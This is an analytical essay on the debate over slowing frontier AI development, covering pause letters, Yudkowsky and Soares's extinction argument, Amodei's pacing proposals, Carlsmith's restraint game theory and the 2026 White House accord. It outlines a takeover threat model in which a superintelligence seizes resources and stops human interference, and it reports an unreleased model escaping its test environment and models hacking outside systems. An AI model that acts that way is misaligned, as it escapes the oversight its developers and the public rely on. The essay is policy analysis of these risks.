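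The value of learning can also support the opposite policy, in which regulators wait and companies continue. Sunstein quotes guidance that allowed US agencies to defer a decision to regulate while they gathered data. The side whose mistake would be harder to reverse should wait, and for superintelligence that side is the developers.

That is also the best reason to put the burden of proof on developers. One precedent is a 1992 treaty on the northeast Atlantic, which required countries that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste at sea to report studies showing that it would cause no harm. Drug companies have a similar duty. But a drug company can run a trial on a few thousand people, and no comparable trial exists for a system whose failure might kill everyone. Unless developers could meet the standard of proof, putting the burden on them amounts to a permanent ban.

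### Three demands

Supporters of precaution ask for different things. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which gathered tens of thousands of signatures. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is its thesis. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence followed in October 2025.

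| Demand | What would stop | When it could resume |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model | After at least six months, for work on shared safety rules |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Work toward superintelligence anywhere in the world | No set date |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | When there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and also "strong public buy-in" |

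People could sign the letter without believing that extinction was likely, because it also covered propaganda and the loss of jobs. The signatories wanted outside experts to help write rules that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not quickly begin a six-month pause. None of the leading companies paused. The proposal's main weakness was that six months was very little time to meet so high a standard.

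Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger. In an essay for TIME that month he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. The 2025 book gives the full argument:

1. Developers do not design an AI system's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, without understanding what results.
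2. The system will therefore want things that only loosely match what its training rewarded. Evolution shaped people to seek energy-rich food, and they invented sweeteners with no calories.
3. A superintelligence with almost any such goals would do better by taking the resources people need and preventing them from interfering.
4. It would win the conflict, because it would be far better at planning and inventing.
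5. People would get no second attempt, since the first failure with such a system would kill them.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. They want an international ban that covers even fairly small collections of unmonitored AI chips, and suggest a limit of eight of 2024's most advanced chips. They also want to outlaw research into making AI more efficient, since better methods would let people do more with fewer chips.

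The claims about training and second attempts are plausible. The weakest step is the inference from imperfect goals to goals incompatible with human survival. A system that cared about human welfare a little, or in a slightly distorted way, might leave people alive. Its developers might also learn enough from weaker systems to correct the worst errors. These doubts are good reasons to reject near-certainty of extinction, but they are fully consistent with a 10% chance of it.

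Near-certainty of extinction makes the ban much easier to defend, though the ban does not depend on it. If superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, the cures expected from it would almost certainly never arrive, and a ban would give up very little. That would almost automatically satisfy Gardiner's condition about further gains. Near-certainty also explains why Yudkowsky and Soares set no end date, since a fixed pause is of little use if nobody expects to solve the problem during it. At a 10% chance of extinction, a ban would give up a real chance of benefits, and its supporters have to say how long it should last and how the time should be used.

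Signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence need only think that the danger is substantial. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. In the same announcement, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that experts want to ban superintelligence. Both descriptions fit the text, which calls for a prohibition that could later be lifted.

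This openness probably helped attract support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted more than 50,000 signatories and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. They ranged from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, to Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. But the text does not specify who would judge whether a consensus exists or how strong public support must be. The threshold for superintelligence is also unclear. The announcement defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, while the statement's preface, reproduced in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, refers to essentially all cognitive tasks, so a company could meet the first definition well before the second.

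The institute's poll found that 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark claimed, based on the second figure, that 95% do not want a race to superintelligence. That goes too far, since someone can want regulation and still want to reach superintelligence first. Whether building superintelligence should require the public's consent is a separate question from whether it is safe.

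### Doubts about intelligence itself

David Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, questions the assumption, shared by most supporters of precaution, that aligned superintelligence would be wonderful. Klotz argues that general intelligence has not proved its value over evolutionary time. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 and has already invented several ways to destroy itself. Small bodies and flexible diets helped animals survive the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs, but there is no sign that intelligence did.

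Klotz infers from this that the danger lies in general intelligence itself. Any mind able to change the world in powerful ways can also change it in ways it fails to predict, so even a well-aligned system might cause a catastrophe. If such systems were conscious, their makers would also owe them a chance to flourish, and might be creating beings with a built-in tendency toward self-destruction. Klotz wants developers to show that the risks are manageable, but he does not ask for a prohibition. He bases this position on what he calls the strongest form of the precautionary principle, although his wording is close to the weak form in the Rio Declaration.

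The evolutionary comparison is shaky. Horseshoe crabs are a lineage of many species, most of them extinct, whereas *Homo sapiens* is a single species, so it would be fairer to compare horseshoe crabs with mammals or primates. Klotz admits that only survivors are around to be counted. He also claims that intelligence may be the only biological strategy that threatens the species using it, but cyanobacteria, his own example of success, may be a counterexample. Many geologists think the oxygen cyanobacteria released helped cause a global ice age, which would have endangered the bacteria too.

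Klotz thinks the best objection is that only an intelligent species could deflect an asteroid. He replies that people have so far created dangers faster than ways to prevent them. This worry is serious even without the example of horseshoe crabs, and it gives people who expect alignment to succeed a reason for caution. But most people value other things more than long survival, and few would give up medicine and music so that humanity could last as long as bacteria.

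### What precaution would give up

Few of these authors deny that AI could bring great benefits. The pause letter described a long "AI summer" in which society would enjoy the systems it already had and adapt to them. The preface to the Statement on Superintelligence begins by acknowledging that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity. One signatory, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, wants people to "rapidly" develop tools that cure diseases.

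They propose keeping narrow AI, meaning systems that solve specific problems in fields such as health, energy and education, and forgoing superintelligence. Yudkowsky's exception is much smaller. In the TIME essay, he said he might allow systems trained only for biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet and without the ability to talk or plan. He would drop even that exception if it complicated a shutdown.

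If narrow systems can deliver most of the cures, a ban on superintelligence gives up much less, and accelerationists have much less reason to reject Gardiner's rule. The actor Stephen Fry, another signatory, goes further and says there is "simply no need" for superintelligence to get the most from AI. His claim is as much about biology and engineering as ethics, and the statement contains no evidence for it. A ban could also make narrow systems worse, since researchers might use general models to design and train them. A government that adopted the proposal would have to decide which general models could stay in use, and the statement doesn't specify which systems short of superintelligence should be allowed.

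## The dual-imperative case

People who hold the dual-imperative position think the danger from AI depends heavily on how companies build it and how societies govern it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that developing AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and he asks how to build AI as well as whether to. Andreessen and Yudkowsky, by contrast, both regard the danger as largely outside developers' control, though Andreessen thinks AI will never turn on people and Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill them.

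Whether a terrorist can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer adds and how well the developer tests them. The risk of people losing control of the model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether the company will hold it back when something looks wrong. If, hypothetically, a careless developer would run a 10% chance of catastrophe and a careful one a 1% chance, then whether AI's benefits are worth its risks would depend on who develops it.

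This is true, but it does little to support the position. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree that the danger depends on the method and add that nobody has a method that works. The position therefore also depends on the claim that developers can find good enough methods in time. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

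People who hold the dual-imperative position reject a ban partly because it would mean giving up AI's benefits. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei guessed that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He reasoned that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, he argued, often years later than they could have. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Amodei thought that far more researchers of that quality might raise the rate of discovery tenfold, but doubted it would rise a hundredfold, because cells grow at their own speed and some experiments have to wait for others.

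The other reason is that authoritarian governments might build the technology instead. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Since 2024 he has proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that shares chips and AI's benefits among members and denies chips to adversaries. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country and doesn't make it a threat to others. That is a fair criticism of treating every autocracy as an aggressor, but Amodei is also concerned about what a government could do with an overwhelming military lead. Other countries would have reason to fear any government with such a lead, including a democratic one, so the argument supports preventing any country from gaining that lead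 at least as well as it supports trying to win it.

Amodei is also impatient with some of the people who want a halt. In the January essay, he complains that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people discussing AI risk called for extreme actions that the evidence didn't justify, and he connects this with the political backlash that followed. His account is debatable, since companies with money at stake also had reasons to resist regulation.

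But Amodei considers it reckless to build as fast as possible. He argued in 2024 that market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas the risks "are not predetermined", so work on the risks changes more. This is a good argument for working on safety, but it doesn't show that someone worried about the risks should run an AI company.

### Taking part in order to steer

Amodei's case for running one is what he calls the "Race to the Top". It is supposed to work like this:

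1. A company builds frontier models carefully, develops methods for shaping their behavior and preventing misuse, and publishes them.
2. Other companies can then adopt the methods without having to invent them.
3. Talented people prefer to work for the careful company. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided the matter, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it after hearing this from a few people. Customers and journalists sometimes exert similar pressure.
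4. The company also publishes detailed analyses of the risks, which help the public to oversee the whole industry.

If this works, the total danger is lower than it would be without the company. Amodei says the strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind.

The evidence is mostly his account of his own company. The hiring step is believable, because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But this pressure probably works best for practices that require little sacrifice. A rival might publish a safety report to please recruits, but it is much less likely to hold back a profitable model for six months, and the practices that require more sacrifice may matter most.

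Critics also object that even a careful company adds a competitor to the race. Amodei concedes much of this. He writes that the strategy works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." He replies that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy despite many mistakes. In the January essay, he also argued that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will nearly as fast.

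That last reply is hard to reconcile with the Race to the Top. If rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices for fear of losing recruits and customers, they presumably copy its better products for the same reason, and more eagerly. Suppose Anthropic's existence brings superintelligence forward by three months. Everyone then loses three months of safety work, including people who never agreed to the tradeoff. The tradeoff is still worthwhile if Anthropic's methods reduce the danger by more than three more months of safety work would have, but nobody has a reliable measure of either effect.

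OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, gives a similar reason for taking part: the company must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AI affects society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. But the charter also makes a promise that the Race to the Top lacks. If a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. Typically, this would happen when the project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise would directly address racing, except that OpenAI decides which competitors qualify, and a company that has spent billions of dollars trying to win has a strong incentive to decide that none do.

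Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He has also signed a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and he told TIME in 2023 that he would advocate "not moving fast and breaking things." Hassabis trusts competition less than Amodei does. He has proposed an international research project for the last steps to AGI, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN, alongside a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to watch for unsafe projects. This would remove much of the pressure to race, but unlike a Race to the Top, which a company can start by itself, it requires governments to cooperate.

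All three companies make money from the work their leaders describe as a duty. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's June proposals would bring new accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its dominance, or uses frightening scenarios as marketing. The Decoder reported similar criticism of the January essay and noted Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Amodei had worried in 2024 that an AI company that talked too much about benefits would sound like a propagandist, and critics now make the same charge about its warnings of danger.

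The proposed rules would bind Anthropic too, so the conflict of interest matters more for Amodei's promise to stop. If Anthropic decides for itself whether safe AI is still possible, the people making that judgment would lose a fortune by answering no. Outside evaluators and binding law reduce this problem, and Amodei asks for both.

Amodei's June proposals call for stricter oversight of AI models but faster approval of the products people make with them. Qualified third parties would have to test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, much as aviation authorities can ground an unsafe airplane. In medicine, he is more worried that regulators will be too slow. A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get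 through American or European approval, and he wants agencies to set standards now for accepting AI predictions of toxicity and doses in place of some experiments.

This is a sensible division of labor, and it shows that the two duties often don't conflict. Faster drug approval doesn't make AI less safe, and could help defend against pandemics. But sometimes the same model is the best at designing both drugs and weapons, and blocking it would delay the drugs. Amodei would let the government block such a model if the risk were unacceptable, but he doesn't say how much risk is unacceptable or whether the delay should affect the decision.

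### Choosing what to speed up

People can avoid some of these conflicts by changing the order in which technologies arrive, slowing dangerous ones and speeding up those that make people safer. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the name for this idea to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. The practice is much older than the name. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives the example of the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era, who spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack in order to make aggressive war impractical.

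In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues developed the idea into a principle for governments and research funders. Some of the protective technologies they describe make a dangerous technology safer, some defend against it from outside, and others do the same job with less risk. Clean energy is one of the last kind, and Sandbrink and colleagues use it to show that governments already favor some technologies because they prevent harm. To apply the principle, people must be able to foresee roughly what a technology will do and have some influence over when it arrives.

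The danger from engineered viruses depends partly on how soon vaccines against them are available. Suppose that in five years AI will let a small group design a pandemic virus, and that in eight years companies will be able to produce a vaccine against any new virus within days. If the chance of an attack is 2% a year, the total chance over the three-year gap is about 6%. Extra money that brings the vaccines forward by two years cuts this to 2%. If developers and governments also keep the ability to design viruses out of general use for one more year, the gap disappears without making any patient wait longer for a cure.

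The numbers are invented, and the example is simpler than real cases. A model that has learned enough virology to design vaccines has also learned much of what is needed to design viruses, so developers may be unable to release one ability without the other. The principle works better for protections without this double use, such as air filters in public buildings or screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA. It is also not always obvious which technologies are dangerous overall, since a risky one may be a necessary step toward a protective one.

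Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the idea a political form in a 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*. He called it d/acc, deliberately echoing e/acc. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) expands the name as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He is enthusiastic about technology in general but fears that superintelligence could kill people or permanently take power away from them. The cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher summarizes his reasoning as a contrast between worlds where attack is easier and worlds where defense is easier. It is bad, for example, if making a virus is easier than making a vaccine.

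D/acc differs from differential development in general by emphasizing decentralization. A government could protect people from engineered viruses by watching every laboratory and every computer, but people would then need protection in case the government abused that surveillance. Air filters and secure software protect whoever uses them, so nobody has to decide first who the good people are. Buterin's approach therefore suits people who fear concentrated power as much as they fear AI.

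It is less clear who would pay for protective technologies. Nielsen admires Buterin's essay for managing tensions instead of offering a total vision. But he notes that Buterin denies that maximizing profit will fund the right technologies, then doesn't specify what should change. Profit wouldn't fund a vaccine against a virus that nobody has made yet, for example, because the vaccine would have no customers. Governments could subsidize protection or tax activities that create danger, as a carbon price taxes emissions, but they would first have to measure the danger.

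Differential development also helps much less against a misaligned superintelligence than against human attackers. No filter or vaccine protects against a system that can plan better than the people who install those defenses. The main protective technology here is alignment research, and if it falls behind AI capabilities, someone has to slow the development of those capabilities. Buterin accepts this to some extent. If milder rules proved inadequate, he would favor a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical time.

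### Building the brakes

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity. His *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) divides the task into three abilities. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. A company with only the first two could know that its next model was too dangerous and still build it because its competitors were about to build theirs.

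Carlsmith wants governments and companies to be able to stop AI development even if they don't need to stop now, which he calls "building the brakes". He writes that if survival required slowing down, at present "our plan is to die", and he thinks opponents of restraint often avoid this obvious problem. Unless they deny that AI could realistically kill everyone, he thinks they have to say what they would do in that case.

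A common reply is that rivals would never slow down together, because each does better by racing whatever the other does. This is the situation that game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith answers that AI may be closer to a stag hunt, a game in which each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does. In his example, a country believes that there is a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. Let a surviving world be worth 100 to the country if it leads, 60 if its rival leads and 80 if they share power, with extinction worth 0. If both rush, let each be equally likely to win. These values are invented, but they give the following expected results for the country:

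| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country goes slowly | 72 | 24 |
| Country rushes | 50 | 37 |

The country should rush if its rival rushes but go slowly if its rival does, because rushing would then lose 22 points. Rushing alone would be better only if the country valued a world it led at more than 1.8 times a shared one. So a government that assumes its rival will race can cause the race it fears. But the hopeful outcome, in which both go slowly, depends on both governments believing in the danger, and Carlsmith acknowledges that a government that doesn't may rush regardless.

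Carlsmith also acknowledges practical problems with a pause. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. He expects a pause to slow such progress, and thinks controls on chips could hold for at least a few years, though probably not for decades.

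Restarting is difficult too. Carlsmith wants a system that approves further steps as they become safe, instead of a single long pause. Within one country, a regulator could inspect a company's safety case and keep its secrets, but between the United States and China, any inspector who saw enough to judge a model might pass the methods to the other side. Governments might solve this by merging their projects, but that would concentrate enormous power, which is among Carlsmith's greatest worries. Democracies could also lose their lead by holding back. He still thinks restraint is worth serious effort, and disagrees with people who would give up alignment research to campaign only for a ban.

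Unlike Amodei, Carlsmith also offers a rule for when the two duties conflict. He applies the earlier break-even test to estimates of the risks people face while they wait. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, and he puts civilization's risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, delay is worthwhile as long as it reduces the danger from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks this is quite easy to achieve for several years.

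Suppose the chance of catastrophe starts at 10% and successive years of work reduce it to 7%, 5%, 4% and 3.5%. Someone who counts only people alive today should stop waiting after the third year, because the fourth would reduce the risk by 0.5 points while the delay does harm equivalent to 0.75 points. Someone who cares mainly about civilization's survival should keep waiting. The first person would therefore launch superintelligence with a 4% chance of disaster, which supporters of precaution would find outrageous. Carlsmith accepts the general point and warns against demanding something like a formal proof of safety before development resumes, because waiting is also dangerous. His rule is clear, but it requires an estimate of how much each year of work reduces the risk, which risk evaluation is not yet good enough to provide.

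## Pacing: slowing development without stopping it

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it more exactly as moderating when developers in one country, or in the whole world, build AI above a specified level of capability.

A pause stops work on more capable models for a while and then lets it resume at full speed. It can produce the same delay as pacing. A company a year away from a dangerous capability would reach it in two years whether it worked at half speed or paused for a year. But pacing gives safety researchers a series of gradually better models to study, and it has no end date after which companies rush to catch up. Pacing is harder to check, though, because an inspector can tell fairly easily whether a company has stopped training, but whether it is going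 slowly enough is a matter of judgment.

### From an option to a plan

On 4 June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published *When AI Builds Itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. The institute wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (reprinted in Genetic Literacy Project, *Viewpoint—Recursive self-improvement*, 2026). It promised to research the systems that a credible slowdown would require.

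Fortune described this as a call for an industrywide pause, but an option to pause is a more modest goal. It resembles Carlsmith's idea of building the brakes without yet using them. Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026) responded by warning of "a runaway to superintelligence" and noting that companies had ignored the institute's 2023 call for a pause. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies also signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing.

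OpenAI slowed down before Amodei published his plan. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. On 11 September, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Sam Altman had since told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies.

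Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared the next day. He argues for slowing down because of the faster progress since the summer and the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. In 2023 he considered a slowdown premature, when studying alignment felt like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He proposes three steps.

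1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support to be legal.
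3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. It would let outsiders check whether a company that promised to slow down was doing so, though it does not itself slow anything down. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, singles out this line as the essay's most useful admission.

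The steps that would slow development depend on other people. Amodei wants coordinated pacing so that companies have time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage or the American lead. This is possible only if rivals slow down too. He is therefore trying to reach the good outcome in Carlsmith's stag hunt, where each player holds back as long as the others do.

### Who agreed and who did not

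*AI* (Parekh, 2026), a two-part commentary on Amodei's essays, reports that Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, agreed to the idea within hours. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, and Washington then called the idea a hoax.

The supporters had different starting points. Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and said that pacing does not mean stopping innovation. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that he also warned against concentrating AI power in a few hands. Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter, which Amodei still thinks came too early. Hassabis has proposed an international project for the last steps to AGI, so he might see pacing by separate companies as a stopgap. All of them found it easy to agree quickly because the essay set no speed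 or date.

The administration's rejection fits the accelerationist view that people who want restrictions have to prove they are needed. But 17 days after the essay, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

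- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

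The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though it says laws may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

Self-policing depends on executives listening to their own staff. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's outside auditor and board committee could help with this problem, but nobody outside the company could force it to act on their findings.

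The signatories gave different accounts of what they had signed. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a success already achieved. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Huang said that "safety is how trust is earned". Zuckerberg and Huang both treat safety as a way to help people accept AI, and any accelerationist could support it for that reason. Accelerationists and people who hold the dual-imperative position can therefore agree on audits, but they disagree about whether a bad audit should delay a model, which the accord does not address.

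### A draft law and a fourteen-day wait

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he now proposes legislation based on five principles:

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies assess every new frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organizations they license, test the models, and the government can block dangerous ones, much as Amodei proposed in June. The power covers training runs and internal use as well as releases.
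3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them.
4. **A speed limit.** For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. An agency could make this waiting period much longer.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** An agency blocks the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

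Parekh points out that the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a license to train, since an agency could stop a training run even without imminent danger. In January, Amodei wanted governments to wait for stronger evidence of imminent danger before acting so forcefully. He also wants federal law to be a floor, so that states can go further, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even when they obey the law. This puts him in direct conflict with an administration that has tried to curb state AI laws.

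The speed limit addresses recursive self-improvement, which the economics blog Noahpinion calls the biggest question in the pacing debate. Companies have long used AI for small jobs such as making chips' calculations more efficient, and Amodei does not object to this. He wants to prevent the extreme version, in which AI would improve itself without any human involvement or understanding.

For the fifth principle, Amodei also considered capping the computing power that companies use for capabilities research, but he chose safety thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project prefers caps. An inspector can count chips, whereas experts will dispute whether safeguards are good enough because they can currently measure so little. But a cap slows careful and careless companies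 equally. It would also reduce demand for Nvidia's chips, as Parekh notes, so Huang would have more reason to oppose it.

Anthropic has voluntarily taken several steps that Amodei calls experiments. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable, though safety researchers can use it. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model from November to at least January, and it is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security. According to Parekh, it has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that no specific security incident prompted the delay in pretraining.

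Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It takes the dual-imperative position, giving human empowerment as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as companies demonstrated better safeguards, and one yardstick would be perplexity, which usually measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September.

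Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This seems too harsh, because a limit that rises only after a company proves its safeguards work could still hold that company back for years. But someone has to decide whether the proof is good enough, and Parekh notes that OpenAI's essay mentions no role for government and no means of enforcement.

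### How much time pacing would buy

Supporters of precaution object that these measures are far too weak for the danger their proponents describe. Lifland gives median estimates of how long the measures would delay AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

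| Waiting period | Automated AI research (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The delays are short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose each new model makes research 30% faster than the last. In a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model do work that would have taken 46 days with the new one, so they lose only 14 days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, they would lose 30 days. The wait therefore slows progress most when a model is a big improvement, which is when extra time is most useful. This is an advantage of Amodei's design, even if 60 days is too short.

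Delaying pretraining matters even less. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. He thinks the model somewhat underestimates the delay. All these figures are uncertain, and they come from closely related models rather than independent ones.

Amodei hoped that pacing would gain an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities. A 60-day wait would fall well short of that, so his argument seems to require something considerably stricter. His fifth principle might provide it, depending on where the agency set the thresholds and how firmly it enforced them.

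For accelerationists, a small reduction in risk would also be enough to justify a short delay. With the invented figures used earlier, a 126-day delay would mean about 3.5 million more deaths, and it would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 0.04 percentage points. On these numbers, an accelerationist who thinks the danger is real would find it hard to oppose a 60-day delay, but a delay that short would hardly satisfy a supporter of precaution.

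Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but after Amodei's second essay he puts the proposed speed at 85. Even if the 14-day wait stopped all progress and applied to six generations of models, it would gain only 84 days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop whatever its rivals do. Vitalik Buterin, who is usually enthusiastic about technology, has also criticized the argument that a company shouldn't stop alone.

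This reply is strong if Anthropic's work is likely to kill everyone. But Amodei believes that careful developers can make the risks very small, and that if Anthropic stopped on its own, it would leave the field to less careful developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, rejects the belief that care can make the risks very small, and considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. If he is right, getting other companies to match those standards would do little good.

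Lifland wants governments to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that fails, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. He accepts much of Amodei's concern about authoritarian governments, but thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years rather than one or two. They disagree mainly about how hard alignment is, and much less about what to do if it is hard.

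### Who gains from a slowdown

Critics also suspect that the companies are acting in their own interest. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public, at a valuation near $1 trillion, only days before the June statement. A company that describes its product as dangerously powerful may impress investors as well as regulators. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading when Amodei announced the waiting period in November.

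The timing is suggestive but proves little, since Anthropic had warned about these dangers for years. The share price is also weak evidence, though it suggests that investors did not expect the new restrictions to hurt much. OpenAI had its own practical reason to slow down, because a company short of computing power gives up less by delaying a training run. When Altman raised the idea of a coordinated pause, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, according to Siddiqui.

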